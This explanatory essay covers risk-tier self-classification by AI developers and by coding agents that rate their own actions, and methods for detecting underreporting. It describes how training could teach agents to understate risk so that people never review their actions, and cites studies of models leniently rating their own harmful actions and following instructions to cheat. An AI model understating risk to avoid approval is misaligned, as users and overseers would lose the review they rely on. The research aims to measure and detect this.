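Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so large developers also test what their models can do. Their safety frameworks set capability levels for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and list the safeguards that each level requires. The developer decides which level a new model has reached and applies the matching safeguards, often before release. A low rating can save the developer the cost of the safeguards and avoid a delay.

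California and New York have made this self-classification part of the law. A large developer must describe its thresholds and how it tests for them, but it chooses both. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Neither law requires an official to approve the declared capability level before release.

California protects employees who assess catastrophic risks when they report violations. The state's attorney general can also sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in nearly $10 million a week, so a short delay could cost it more than the fine. Damage to its reputation may be a stronger deterrent.

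A developer can also change the levels. California requires it to publish a materially modified framework and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't require anyone to approve the change. If a company finds its new model is about to reach a burdensome level, it could legally redefine that level. This would be close to relabelling, although better knowledge of the risks can be a good reason to make the same change.

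Developers have sometimes chosen the stricter level when they were unsure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which required stronger protection against theft of the model and its use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached the capability threshold for this level, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. This works like a high default tier, because doubt leads to more safeguards.

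Such cases show that developers don't always choose the least demanding level, but they can't show how often developers choose one that is too low. A company has good reason to publicise its caution, while a rating that is too low may leave no sign that outsiders could notice. Caution is also less of a burden when the safeguards are nearly ready.

OpenAI made a similar choice in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without all the safeguards its own framework required at that level. The allegedly missing safeguards were meant to guard against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

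OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said its tests suggested that the model lacked such autonomy, but The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show this.

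OpenAI had declared the higher level, so the dispute was over what that level required. A developer can accept a strict tier and still reduce its burden by reading the duties narrowly. Whether this was strategic depends on why OpenAI read its framework that way, which outsiders can't see. Motive may matter less legally, because SB 53 excuses false statements about risk made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

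## Whether AI agents could learn to report lower risk

Developers rate a new model's capabilities before they release it. An AI agent built on that model may then rate thousands of its own actions, and each rating can decide whether a person sees the action before it happens. The agent's training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks without stopping to ask, so it could learn to report lower risk even though it has no compliance costs to reduce.

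### Who decides when a person must approve

Some products let the agent rate the risk of its own actions. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can have the model fill in a risk field with each command that could change something. In OpenHands' *Security*, low risk covers reading and searching, medium covers editing files, and high covers deleting files, running system commands or gaining extra privileges. By default, the agent stops for the user only if the rating is high or unknown. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) explains that the agent then waits until the user accepts or rejects the action.

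Cline, another coding assistant, has no fixed list of safe commands either. According to Cline's *Auto Approve*, the model marks each command as needing approval or not. Users who have turned on automatic approval for safe commands are asked only about those marked as needing approval. Self-rating takes little extra compute because the model produces the rating with the command, so no second model has to run.

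Other products give the decision to a second model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't reach the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer model can approve or deny the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, and three cases ended with a question to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the conversation and the agent's actions but not its hidden reasoning.

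Anthropic made a similar arrangement the default for most subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026. A classifier model sorts the agent's actions into safe and risky before they run.

Fixed rules are the third arrangement. According to Anthropic, an organisation can list actions that must never run in Claude Code, and the software blocks them before they reach the classifier. Codex also uses a fixed rule, the boundary of its sandbox, to determine which actions go to the reviewer. An agent can't change how a rule applies by describing an action more mildly, but rules cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated.

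*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenHands can now combine the agent's own risk rating with fixed patterns, such as one for catastrophic deletions, and an outside service's assessment. It uses the highest rating, so the agent's matters only where the other checks find nothing wrong.

Many users also choose little oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. These users lower the tier openly, whereas an agent's biased rating of its own risk would be harder to notice, because the user would think the stricter setting was still working.

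### How training could bias self-ratings

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common. If attempts in which the model gives a low risk rating tend to score better, low ratings become more common, even if the model never recognises a danger and decides to hide it.

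Asking for approval could lower an agent's score during training for mundane reasons. If nobody is there to answer, an agent that stops to ask may never finish the task. If a simulated user answers and nearly always agrees, asking only adds delay. Anthropic reports that real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts.

As an illustration, suppose an agent is about to take a high-risk action. If it gives the correct rating, it has to seek approval, which reduces its reward by 0.2. If it gives a low rating, it avoids that reduction, but the training system detects the wrong rating 5% of the time and deducts 1. The average deduction is 0.05, so the low rating earns 0.15 more on average and training favours it. This is the expected-penalty condition from incentive theory, with reward in place of money.

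| Chance of catching a wrong low rating | Average deduction | Average gain from the low rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 10% | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Above 20%, training instead favours the correct rating. The developer could also raise the deduction, but at a 5% chance of detection, the deduction would have to exceed 4. A system that penalises only visible damage could easily have a detection rate that low. For example, if one careless deletion in twenty destroys something important, the other nineteen earn the full reward.

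The bias could grow well beyond a slight lean. Let q be the probability that the agent gives this kind of action a low rating, and R the reward for the task itself. The average reward is then

R − 0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.05 × q = R − 0.2 + 0.15q

The average reward rises with q, the probability that the agent gives the low rating, so enough training would produce an agent that almost always gives it. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training pushes q up with a strength proportional to 0.15 × q × (1 − q). The push is weak when q is near zero, because the model produces few low ratings for training to reward. It is about a ninth as strong at q = 1% as at q = 10%. A short training run might therefore barely change a model that starts with q near zero but greatly increase q in a model that starts slightly higher.

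The same arithmetic can lead an agent to ask too often. Suppose the training system sometimes mistakes a correct low rating for a wrong one and deducts 1. If this happens for more than 20% of harmless actions, the agent scores better by rating them high. The developer needs a check that catches more than 20% of wrong low ratings but penalises fewer than 20% of correct ones.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that the company optimises its main agent to complete the user's task, and that this creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle". They give this as one reason for using a separate reviewer, but they don't report how strong the pressure is or whether it changes risk ratings.

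A bias learned this way would fit the definition of strategic underreporting only loosely. The agent would give low ratings because training had rewarded them, but it might not be trying to avoid the burden of oversight. The result is the same for the user, but the cause matters to the developer. Clearer definitions of risk would help an agent that misunderstands them, but might do little for one that was rewarded for low ratings.

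### Simulated agents that learned to avoid tax

Software agents have discovered tax avoidance by trial and error in simulation. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with after-tax income and fell with work. Each simulation lasted ten tax years of 100 steps, and in some versions another learning program set the tax rates.

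High-earning agents learned to move work from one year to another so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. This reduces their total tax when rates fall as income rises. Under an invented tax of 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on the rest, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. If the two rates are swapped, the first agent pays 20 and the second still pays 60. Zheng and colleagues didn't see agents move income this way under a simplified version of the US federal income tax, where rates rise with income. The first version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), had also reported that agents varied their income across tax periods.

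The agents avoided tax by changing when they worked. The simulation taxed their actual earnings and gave them no way to declare a false income, so the result is not evidence of dishonesty.

Later simulations use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), models play workers with different personas and adjust how much they work in response to the tax schedule. This is weaker evidence about learning from reward, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about how people react to taxes and may be imitating them. The agents in the earlier simulation had no such text to imitate.

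Toy economies can therefore show that reward is enough for an agent to find a gap in the rules that nobody pointed out, but not how often a coding agent would understate a risk. Zheng and colleagues trained their agents on up to a billion samples, and every coin saved in tax added to the reward. A coding agent might face few approval decisions in training, and each might affect its score only slightly.

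### How well language models judge their own actions

An agent can also give a wrong rating because it doesn't recognise the risk. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, started from 328 recordings of agents taking risky actions with simulated tools. They turned each recording into three tests for nine language models:

- In the knowledge test, the model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered, and said whether this was risky. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time.
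- In the identification test, the model read the full recording, with its commands and outputs. The average fell to 78%.
- In the execution test, the model took over just before the risky step. It acted safely only 13% of the time on average.

Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100% on the knowledge and identification tests. The execution test was also strict, since anything below the highest safety score counted as a failure, and the models are now old. But the drop from 98% to 78% is still relevant to self-rating, because a working agent has to judge a specific command in the middle of a task rather than a tidy summary.

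GPT-4o did better on the execution tests when the judgement was separated from the task. It passed 9% of them by default and 54% when its instructions stressed safety. The pass rate rose to 72% when a second copy of the model criticised each proposed action from an abstract description.

Models also tend to judge their own actions more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models score actions for risk or correctness. They presented some actions as text from the user in a new conversation, and others as the model's own output. The models often gave the same content a better score when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that implemented malicious instructions planted in the files.

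In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the leak in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action earlier in the conversation, and longer reasoning didn't reliably remove it.

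The ratings also became less informative. When a model rated code in a new conversation, it scored code that passed its tests above code that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated code in the same response in which it wrote it. OpenHands also collects the rating together with the command, which is a reason to expect some leniency there, although Khullar and colleagues didn't test it.

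None of this is tier avoidance, because a high score had no consequences for the models. It is closer to honest error that leans towards the low tier. This makes agents harder to study than companies, since a low average rating may reflect only this leniency.

Agents' accounts of their own decisions may not help much either. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied agents that made risky decisions in pairs. The agents' statements about who was responsible had little connection with how much they had compromised. Giving them a simple persona also changed how much risk they took, so a deployer could make an agent more reckless without changing its approval settings.

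### Whether agents respond to the cost of asking

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when models hand a decision to a person. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. In the main tests, each model received a clue with a stated accuracy, such as a rule that had been right in 91% of similar cases.

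Whether the model should act or escalate depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The expected loss from acting is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 at 60% and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 at 90%, compared with 1 for escalating.

When the researchers didn't say how bad a mistake was compared with an escalation, the models differed greatly in when they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions at an accuracy of about 53%, so it often acted when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The researchers estimated that Llama 3.3 70B would escalate more than half of its decisions at any accuracy. For six of the eight models, the threshold at which they escalated half of their decisions was above 75% accuracy, so they would escalate too often if a mistake were four times as bad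 as an escalation. However, when the models had to judge their own accuracy without a hint, they overestimated it in 66% of the comparisons.

Stating the cost changed some models' choices. With a cost ratio of four, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model barely improved until it had both the cost and time to reason, which raised its share from 62% to 79%. After the researchers trained it on worked examples of the calculation, it made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision not included in the training.

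The model in this study was right to respond to costs, because it was choosing whether to ask. Rating a risk is a different task, because slower approval may make it sensible to ask less often but doesn't make deleting a customer database any less dangerous. A product like OpenHands uses the agent's rating to decide whether to ask, so to ask less often about the same actions, the agent would have to rate them as safer than they are.

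The closest thing to a test of whether AI agents could learn to report lower risk involves a different kind of report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five commercial models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. In a hiring question, for example, the parts might include a candidate's race and punctuality. Researchers can check such a report by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changes, but this takes several runs, so they can't check everything. A natural policy is to check the parts reported as important.

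That policy rewards the model for reporting zero influence. Suppose a part changes the answer half the time, so the honest report is 0.5. The checker estimates the influence from three runs and deducts the squared difference between the report and the estimate. Because three runs give a noisy estimate, even an honest report loses 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08, on average when it is checked. A report of zero is never checked, so it loses nothing. If the checker instead chooses parts at random, a false zero loses about 0.33 on average when it is checked, so the honest report scores better.

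When given explicit payoffs, the models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully, depending on the checking policy. The effect was much weaker when they had to work out the incentive. Risk ratings create a similar incentive in a product where only a high rating triggers a check. But a model given the payoffs may simply be solving a maths problem, so the result shows that models can find the report that avoids scrutiny, not that they look for it in ordinary work.

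People can also give an agent a reason to misreport. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. In a version with written instructions, GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly followed both requests to be honest and requests to cheat as much as possible. About half of the human agents refused those requests to cheat.

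This suggests that the models had little tendency to cheat unprompted, and that the person giving the instructions was the bigger danger. A deployer who tells an agent to keep interruptions to a minimum may get lower risk ratings without asking for a false one. The experiment used older models, and explicit bans on cheating reduced their compliance with instructions to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it.

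### When deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

When Claude stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting, so these questions were mostly not about risk. A task's complexity also doesn't determine its risk, since a one-line command can delete a database. The figures leave out the risky actions that Claude took without asking, which are the ones that matter for underreporting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude also sorted the stops into categories, so the labels weren't independent.

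High overall accuracy would prove little, because dangerous actions are rare. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. An agent that called every action in that sample reversible would be right 99.2% of the time while missing every irreversible action. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken some unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

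An honest high rating helps only if someone pays attention to it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. But the decline suggests an agent that asks permission for everything can also make oversight worse.

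### Reasons to expect honest ratings

An agent has no reason to report a low tier unless its training or instructions give it one. OpenHands is separate from the models it runs, and a model may have been trained without the OpenHands risk field. Its ratings would then come from its general knowledge of risk. They would have the errors and leniency described above, but the model would not have learned to lower them to avoid waiting for approval. A general habit of finishing tasks without asking could still affect its ratings.

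Many models also lean towards caution, as the escalation study found, and a developer can encourage this. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found in tests of twelve models that telling agents they could quit a task made them safer. Quitting is easier to reward than an accurate rating, but an agent that quits too readily isn't much use.

Developers could also train agents directly to report risk honestly. If they score each rating only against an independent label, without counting the burden of getting approval, an agent gains nothing by rating the risk too low. This would require reliable labels for the training actions, and the reward for finishing the task could still affect the rating if training doesn't keep it separate from the reward for accurate ratings.

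*Training LLMs for honesty via confessions*, by Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, explores a related idea, training models to admit their faults. Khullar and colleagues count confessions among the methods in which a model judges what appears to be its own work, so the leniency they found could affect confessions too.

Having a second model rate the risk removes the most direct incentive to underreport it, because the reviewer gets no reward for finishing the task. The reviewer can still make mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent was overeager, for example by making an irreversible change the user hadn't wanted.

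Learned underreporting seems most likely when the same model does a task and rates its risk, training penalized it for needing approval, and few of its wrong ratings were caught. Outsiders can learn from a product's documentation whether one model does both, but they usually can't find out what its training rewarded.

### An experiment that would measure tier avoidance

No published study seems to have directly measured whether agents lower their risk ratings to avoid needing approval. Researchers have varied who appears to have taken an action, what an agent loses by escalating a decision, and the rule for checking a report, but not what an agent loses by giving a high risk rating. An experiment would have to hold the action fixed, vary what the agent loses by needing approval, and compare the agent's rating with an independent label.

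The researchers could first let an agent work normally and record the actions it proposes. They would then replay each recording up to the proposed action and ask the agent to rate that action's risk. In one version, a person is ready to approve high-risk actions at once. In another, approval takes a day, so the agent would miss its deadline. The replay keeps the action the same in both versions. If the agent could choose a new action each time, it might switch to a safer command when approval was slow. That would be a real response to the delay, but the ratings would be impossible to compare because they would describe different actions.

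The recordings should come from the model under test. Khullar and colleagues found that models were often less lenient, or not lenient at all, when rating someone else's actions, so recordings from another model could make the ratings look more reliable than they are in use.

People who don't know which version the agent saw would label each action as low, medium or high risk, using written definitions. They would need more time than users give to permission prompts. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial model for this. It cuts recordings just before a critical decision and varies the situation, including the amount of oversight and whether the harm is reversible. A panel of language models, validated against human labels, then judges what the agent does next. A test of tier avoidance would have to hold reversibility constant, because changing it changes the correct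 rating.

As with agencies that have lighter and heavier duties, any extra wrong low ratings when approval is slow would be the effect of the delay. The researchers could check whether the agent was avoiding approval, rather than reacting to any mention of a deadline, by adding a version with the same delay but no link between the rating and the need for approval. If the agent was avoiding approval, wrong low ratings should be about as common in that version as when approval is immediate.

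Detecting a small effect would take a fairly large sample. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% reliably, researchers would need about 435 high-risk actions in each version, or probably fewer if they used the same actions in both. Asking the agent to rate the same action a hundred times wouldn't replace testing a wider range of actions. Labelling would probably cost more than running the agent.

This design measures how an agent responds to a drawback of approval that it can see. To find out whether training creates a lasting bias, researchers would have to train several copies of the same model. Approval could reduce reward by 0.2 for some copies and not at all for others, with wrong low ratings caught either 5% or 30% of the time. In the illustrative example, low ratings should become more common only in the copies trained with both the 0.2 penalty and 5% detection. The researchers would then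 test every copy on new actions with no penalty for approval. If the copies trained with the 0.2 penalty and 5% detection still gave more low ratings than the others, training would have created a lasting bias that a deployer couldn't remove just by making approval faster.

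## Ways to detect underreporting

Authorities and researchers can rarely run controlled experiments on how firms, agencies or AI agents choose their tiers, so they usually have to look for underreporting in existing records or inspect systems already in use. This table lists methods in order of how much data they need, from a list of reported numbers to access to the systems themselves.

| Method | Data needed | What it can show |
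|---|---|---|
| Density test | Reported values of a running variable | Whether the number of cases jumps at a threshold |
| Timing test | Dated tier changes in groups with and without a deadline | Whether an approaching duty leads to downgrades |
| Blind relabelling | Descriptions, access to the systems and independent raters | Which tiers are wrong, and whether the paperwork hides it |
| Random audit | A list of low-tier systems and access to a random sample | The share of systems in too low a tier |

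### Density tests

When a tier depends on a number, a researcher can test whether the number of cases drops sharply just above the threshold. A bunching estimator measures how many firms moved and how far, so it needs an estimate of the whole distribution around the threshold. A density test only compares how common cases are just below and just above the threshold, so it requires fewer assumptions but doesn't show how far firms moved.

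McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed the standard version, which a journal published in 2008. The researcher first sorts the cases into very narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold. The next step is to fit a line to the bin heights on each side separately, giving the most weight to the nearest bins. The two lines give an estimated density just below the threshold, f₋, and just above it, f₊. The test statistic is the difference between their natural logarithms:

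θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

Without a jump, θ is zero. If cases are twice as dense just below the threshold as just above it, θ is −0.69.

The standard error of θ is roughly √(4.8 × (1/N₋ + 1/N₊)), where N₋ and N₊ are the numbers of cases below and above the threshold that are close enough to be used in fitting the lines. With 100 cases on each side, the density below must be about 1.8 times the density above for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten on each side, it must be nearly seven times as high. With only a few dozen AI models near a compute threshold, the test can therefore detect only very widespread avoidance.

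The researcher must also choose the bandwidth, meaning how far the lines extend from the threshold. If it is too wide, a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump. Bin width matters much less. In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 cases, the test gave a false alarm about 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) removes the need to sort cases into bins. The method uses the share of cases at or below each value, which forms a curve rising from 0 to 1. The slope of that curve is the density, so the researcher fits a smooth curve to it on each side of the threshold and compares the two slopes there.

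Cattaneo and colleagues tried the method on Head Start, a US programme for poor children. In 1965, the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for grants. If counties had been able to adjust their poverty scores, an unusual number would have scored just on the eligible side of the cutoff. The test found no sign of this, with a p-value of 0.25 or 0.61 depending on the bandwidth, as expected, since the government calculated the scores itself from the 1960 census. McCrary's test also found no sign of it, but it used only 24 bins on each side, whereas one version of the new test used 316 counties on one side and 221 on the other. They warn that the smaller effective sample can make McCrary's test miss real jumps at the cutoff.

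Some tiers depend on two numbers. California's fullest duties, for example, apply only to developers that have a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. *Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD* (2024) tests each number only among cases that exceed the other threshold. A researcher would look for a jump in the distribution of revenue at $500 million among developers with models above 10^26, because other developers have no reason to care about the revenue threshold.

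A jump doesn't prove that anyone lied, and it can have other causes, such as a preference for round numbers or another rule with the same threshold. McCrary found no jump at 50% in the results of elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates can't control the exact count, but found strong evidence of one in votes by House members. Members can trade votes, and the bills most likely to reach a vote are those expected to pass narrowly. The counts could still be accurate even though the outcomes were arranged. Similarly, a jump in training compute could come from developers that really kept their runs below the threshold.

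The test can also miss avoidance if other parties move in the opposite direction. McCrary's example is a school where teachers lower the marks of some pupils who would benefit from summer classes and raise the marks of an equal number who wouldn't. The density stays smooth despite these changes. The same could happen with AI tiers if some vendors exaggerate to reach the high tier and impress customers, while others understate to avoid it.

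### Testing whether a secret limit has leaked

Researchers can look for the same pattern at a threshold meant to be secret. Banks review some transactions above confidential thresholds, and money launderers who knew those thresholds could split large payments to stay below them, a practice called smurfing. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) tested whether criminals had learned the thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients.

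The study used about 50,000 type A and 250,000 type B transactions from 2019, without revealing what the types were. The researchers sorted the transactions by size and fitted a counterfactual distribution that excluded those near the limit, as in a bunching study. Their measure adds the excess below the limit to the shortage above it, as a share of all transactions. To test how little smurfing (splitting transactions to stay under the limit) they could detect, they also added it to simulated data. When they split 0.5% of the transactions, every version of the method detected it. At 0.1%, the method missed it in the smaller dataset, but two of three versions detected it in the larger one.

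The real data showed no sign of smurfing. For type B, the estimates were close to zero, between −0.5% and 0.1%. For type A, they were −1.0% and −3.2%, meaning there were fewer transactions below the limit and more above it than the curve predicted.

The type A result is less reassuring than the simulations suggest. Adding 0.5% smurfing raised the simulated estimates by only 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so real smurfing at that level could still have produced a negative estimate if the curve fitted badly. The type B result is stronger because the curve seems to fit those transactions well.

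Jensen and colleagues could run a second test because the bank abolished the type A limit in 2020 or 2021. If launderers had been staying below the limit, transaction sizes should have changed afterwards. Sizes in the last month under the limit didn't differ significantly from those in the same month a year later, and the same was true for the last two months. Every longer comparison showed a significant difference, but those periods included a Covid lockdown. The researchers had good reason to blame the lockdown rather than smurfing, but they couldn't separate the two with this test alone.

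A deployer could test an AI agent that scores the risk of its own actions by keeping the approval threshold secret. If actions scoring 60 or more need approval and the agent's instructions leave this out, a cluster of scores just below 60 would suggest that the agent had learned the threshold some other way, perhaps in training. If the cluster stays there when the deployer moves the threshold, it may only reflect a habit of choosing certain scores.

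### Timing tests

A timing test checks whether downgrades in oversight tier cluster just before a duty begins. It needs a comparison group of systems from the same period that aren't subject to the deadline, so that an event like a lockdown affects both groups.

| Share of systems moved to a lower tier | Ordinary six months | Six months before the duty starts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems facing the deadline | 4% | 15% | 11 points |
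| Similar systems with no deadline | 3% | 6% | 3 points |

The deadline accounts for an estimated 8 percentage points, or 32 systems, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points. The estimate assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups in earlier years.

Downgrades around a deadline can look like underreporting when they aren't, because a deadline prompts people to read the rules and correct honest mistakes. The timing alone therefore doesn't show why US agencies downgraded tools around April 2026. But an honest review should also move some systems to a higher tier. If downgrades increase and upgrades don't, and independent raters disagree with most of the downgrades, cost is a more likely explanation than honest correction.

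A test that looks for lowered tiers misses providers that chose too low a tier from the start. This will be a particular problem with the EU AI Act, since most providers don't have to classify their systems until 2 December 2027 and will have no earlier tier to lower. Researchers could instead use archived product pages to count how many vendors of hiring tools stop advertising that their software "ranks" candidates in the months before the deadline. Tools sold only outside the EU could be the comparison group.

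The Act's later deadline for AI in regulated products provides another way to check why vendors change their wording. If vendors of hiring tools rewrite their pages in autumn 2027 and makers of regulated products do so eight months later, the deadlines would explain the changes better than a general shift in marketing. Researchers would still have to examine the software, because a vendor may have changed its wording after removing a feature.

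### Blind relabelling

Independent raters can classify a system without knowing which tier its provider chose. To find out what the provider's description leaves out, researchers can give one group of raters only that description and let another group use the system. Both groups should also rate some systems that providers placed in the high tier, so that they can't guess what the researchers suspect.

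For a system that its provider placed in the low tier, the two sets of ratings can combine in four ways.

| Raters who read the description | Raters who use the system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The tier is correct |
| High | High | The provider disclosed the facts but misapplied the rule, honestly or not |
| Low | High | The description is false, vague or out of date |
| High | Low | The tier is correct, but the description makes the system sound riskier than it is |

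Reviewing only the claimant's paperwork can't catch successful misreporting, because the false statement is part of the evidence. If a company writes that its hiring program produces no scores, a reviewer who applies the law perfectly will agree that it is exempt. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because they all read the same false description, and their agreement can make the wrong tier look well supported.

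Suppose one group of raters uses 100 low-tier hiring tools and puts 20 of them in the high tier, while another group reads only the descriptions and picks out 8 of those 20. A paperwork review would have missed the other 12. Researchers would then compare each of the 12 descriptions with the software, sentence by sentence, to separate misreporting from relabelling.

Raters should test the version that customers use. A vendor could supply a demonstration copy with ranking switched off, and raters would then wrongly confirm the low tier. They could run a batch of invented CVs with a customer's settings and check whether a recruiter gets a ranked list.

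Raters' own mistakes can produce many false alarms when most tiers are correct. If 5% of low-tier systems are in the wrong tier, and raters recognise 90% of those but also object to 10% of the correct ones, they will call 14% wrong. The researcher can correct for this with

true share = (observed share − a) / (b − a)

where a is the share of correct tiers that raters reject and b is the share of wrong tiers that they recognise. Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. To estimate a and b, the researcher has to include some systems whose tier is already settled. Raters should also be able to answer "unclear", since even the experts at the appliedAI Institute couldn't classify 11% of German AI startups.

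### Random audits of the low tier

To estimate how common underreporting is, an authority has to inspect a random sample of low-tier systems. If it checks 100 and finds 20 in the wrong tier, the 95% interval for the true share is

20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100)

which is about 12% to 28%. For a register of 10,000 low-tier systems, that means between 1,200 and 2,800 in the wrong tier.

The formula fails if the authority finds no wrong tiers, because it gives an interval of zero width. The authority can instead calculate the largest true share p that would leave a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 100 systems. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3%. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of systems sampled gives nearly the same answer.

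| Systems checked | In the wrong tier | Likely true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12% to 28% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |
| 100 | 0 | No more than 3% |
| 300 | 0 | No more than 1% |

If the register is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects the result, but the inspectors' skill does. If they recognise only half of the wrong tiers and find none in a sample of 100 systems, up to about 6% of the tiers in the register could still be wrong.

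Providers may withdraw a system once the authority selects it for inspection. If providers withdraw 10 of 100 selected systems and 20 of the remaining 90 are misclassified, the misclassified share of the full sample is between 20% and 30%, depending on how many of the withdrawn systems were misclassified. Leaving the withdrawn systems out of the calculation would exclude the providers with the most reason to avoid inspection.

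An authority may want to inspect risky areas more often, but it then has to weight the results by each area's share of the register. Suppose a register holds 9,000 office tools and 1,000 hiring tools, and inspectors check 50 of each. They find 1 office tool (2%) and 15 hiring tools (30%) in the wrong tier. The raw share is 16%, but the estimate for the whole register is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

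Checks prompted by complaints can't show how common underreporting is. If an authority investigates 40 complaints and finds 30 systems in the wrong tier, 75% of those complaints were justified, but the total among all 10,000 systems could be 30 or 3,000. The number of complaints also depends on whether people know that a system exists, as with New York City's hiring law. Complaints are still an efficient way to find individual offenders, so an authority could use most of its inspections to follow up complaints and keep some for a random sample.

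To find unregistered systems, inspectors could start from a list other than the register, such as the software that large employers or public bodies have bought.

### What the Danish tax experiment adds

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority chose half of them at random for a thorough audit and deliberately left the others unaudited.

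People evaded almost no tax on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the authority, but they evaded substantial tax on income that only they reported. The overall evasion rate was modest because third parties reported most income. Auditors probably missed some hidden income, so the real gap in evasion between the two kinds of income may have been even larger.

An AI authority should not publish only an average rate of wrong tiers, because they may be rare where someone else can confirm the facts and common where only the provider knows them. A customer's settings and usage records can show whether recruiters see a ranking, and cloud bills can put an upper limit on training compute, but somebody has to compare these records with the declared tier to detect underreporting.

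The following year, the Danish authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters and the earlier audits raised the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income reported by third parties. This makes it unlikely that the letters caused people to earn more.

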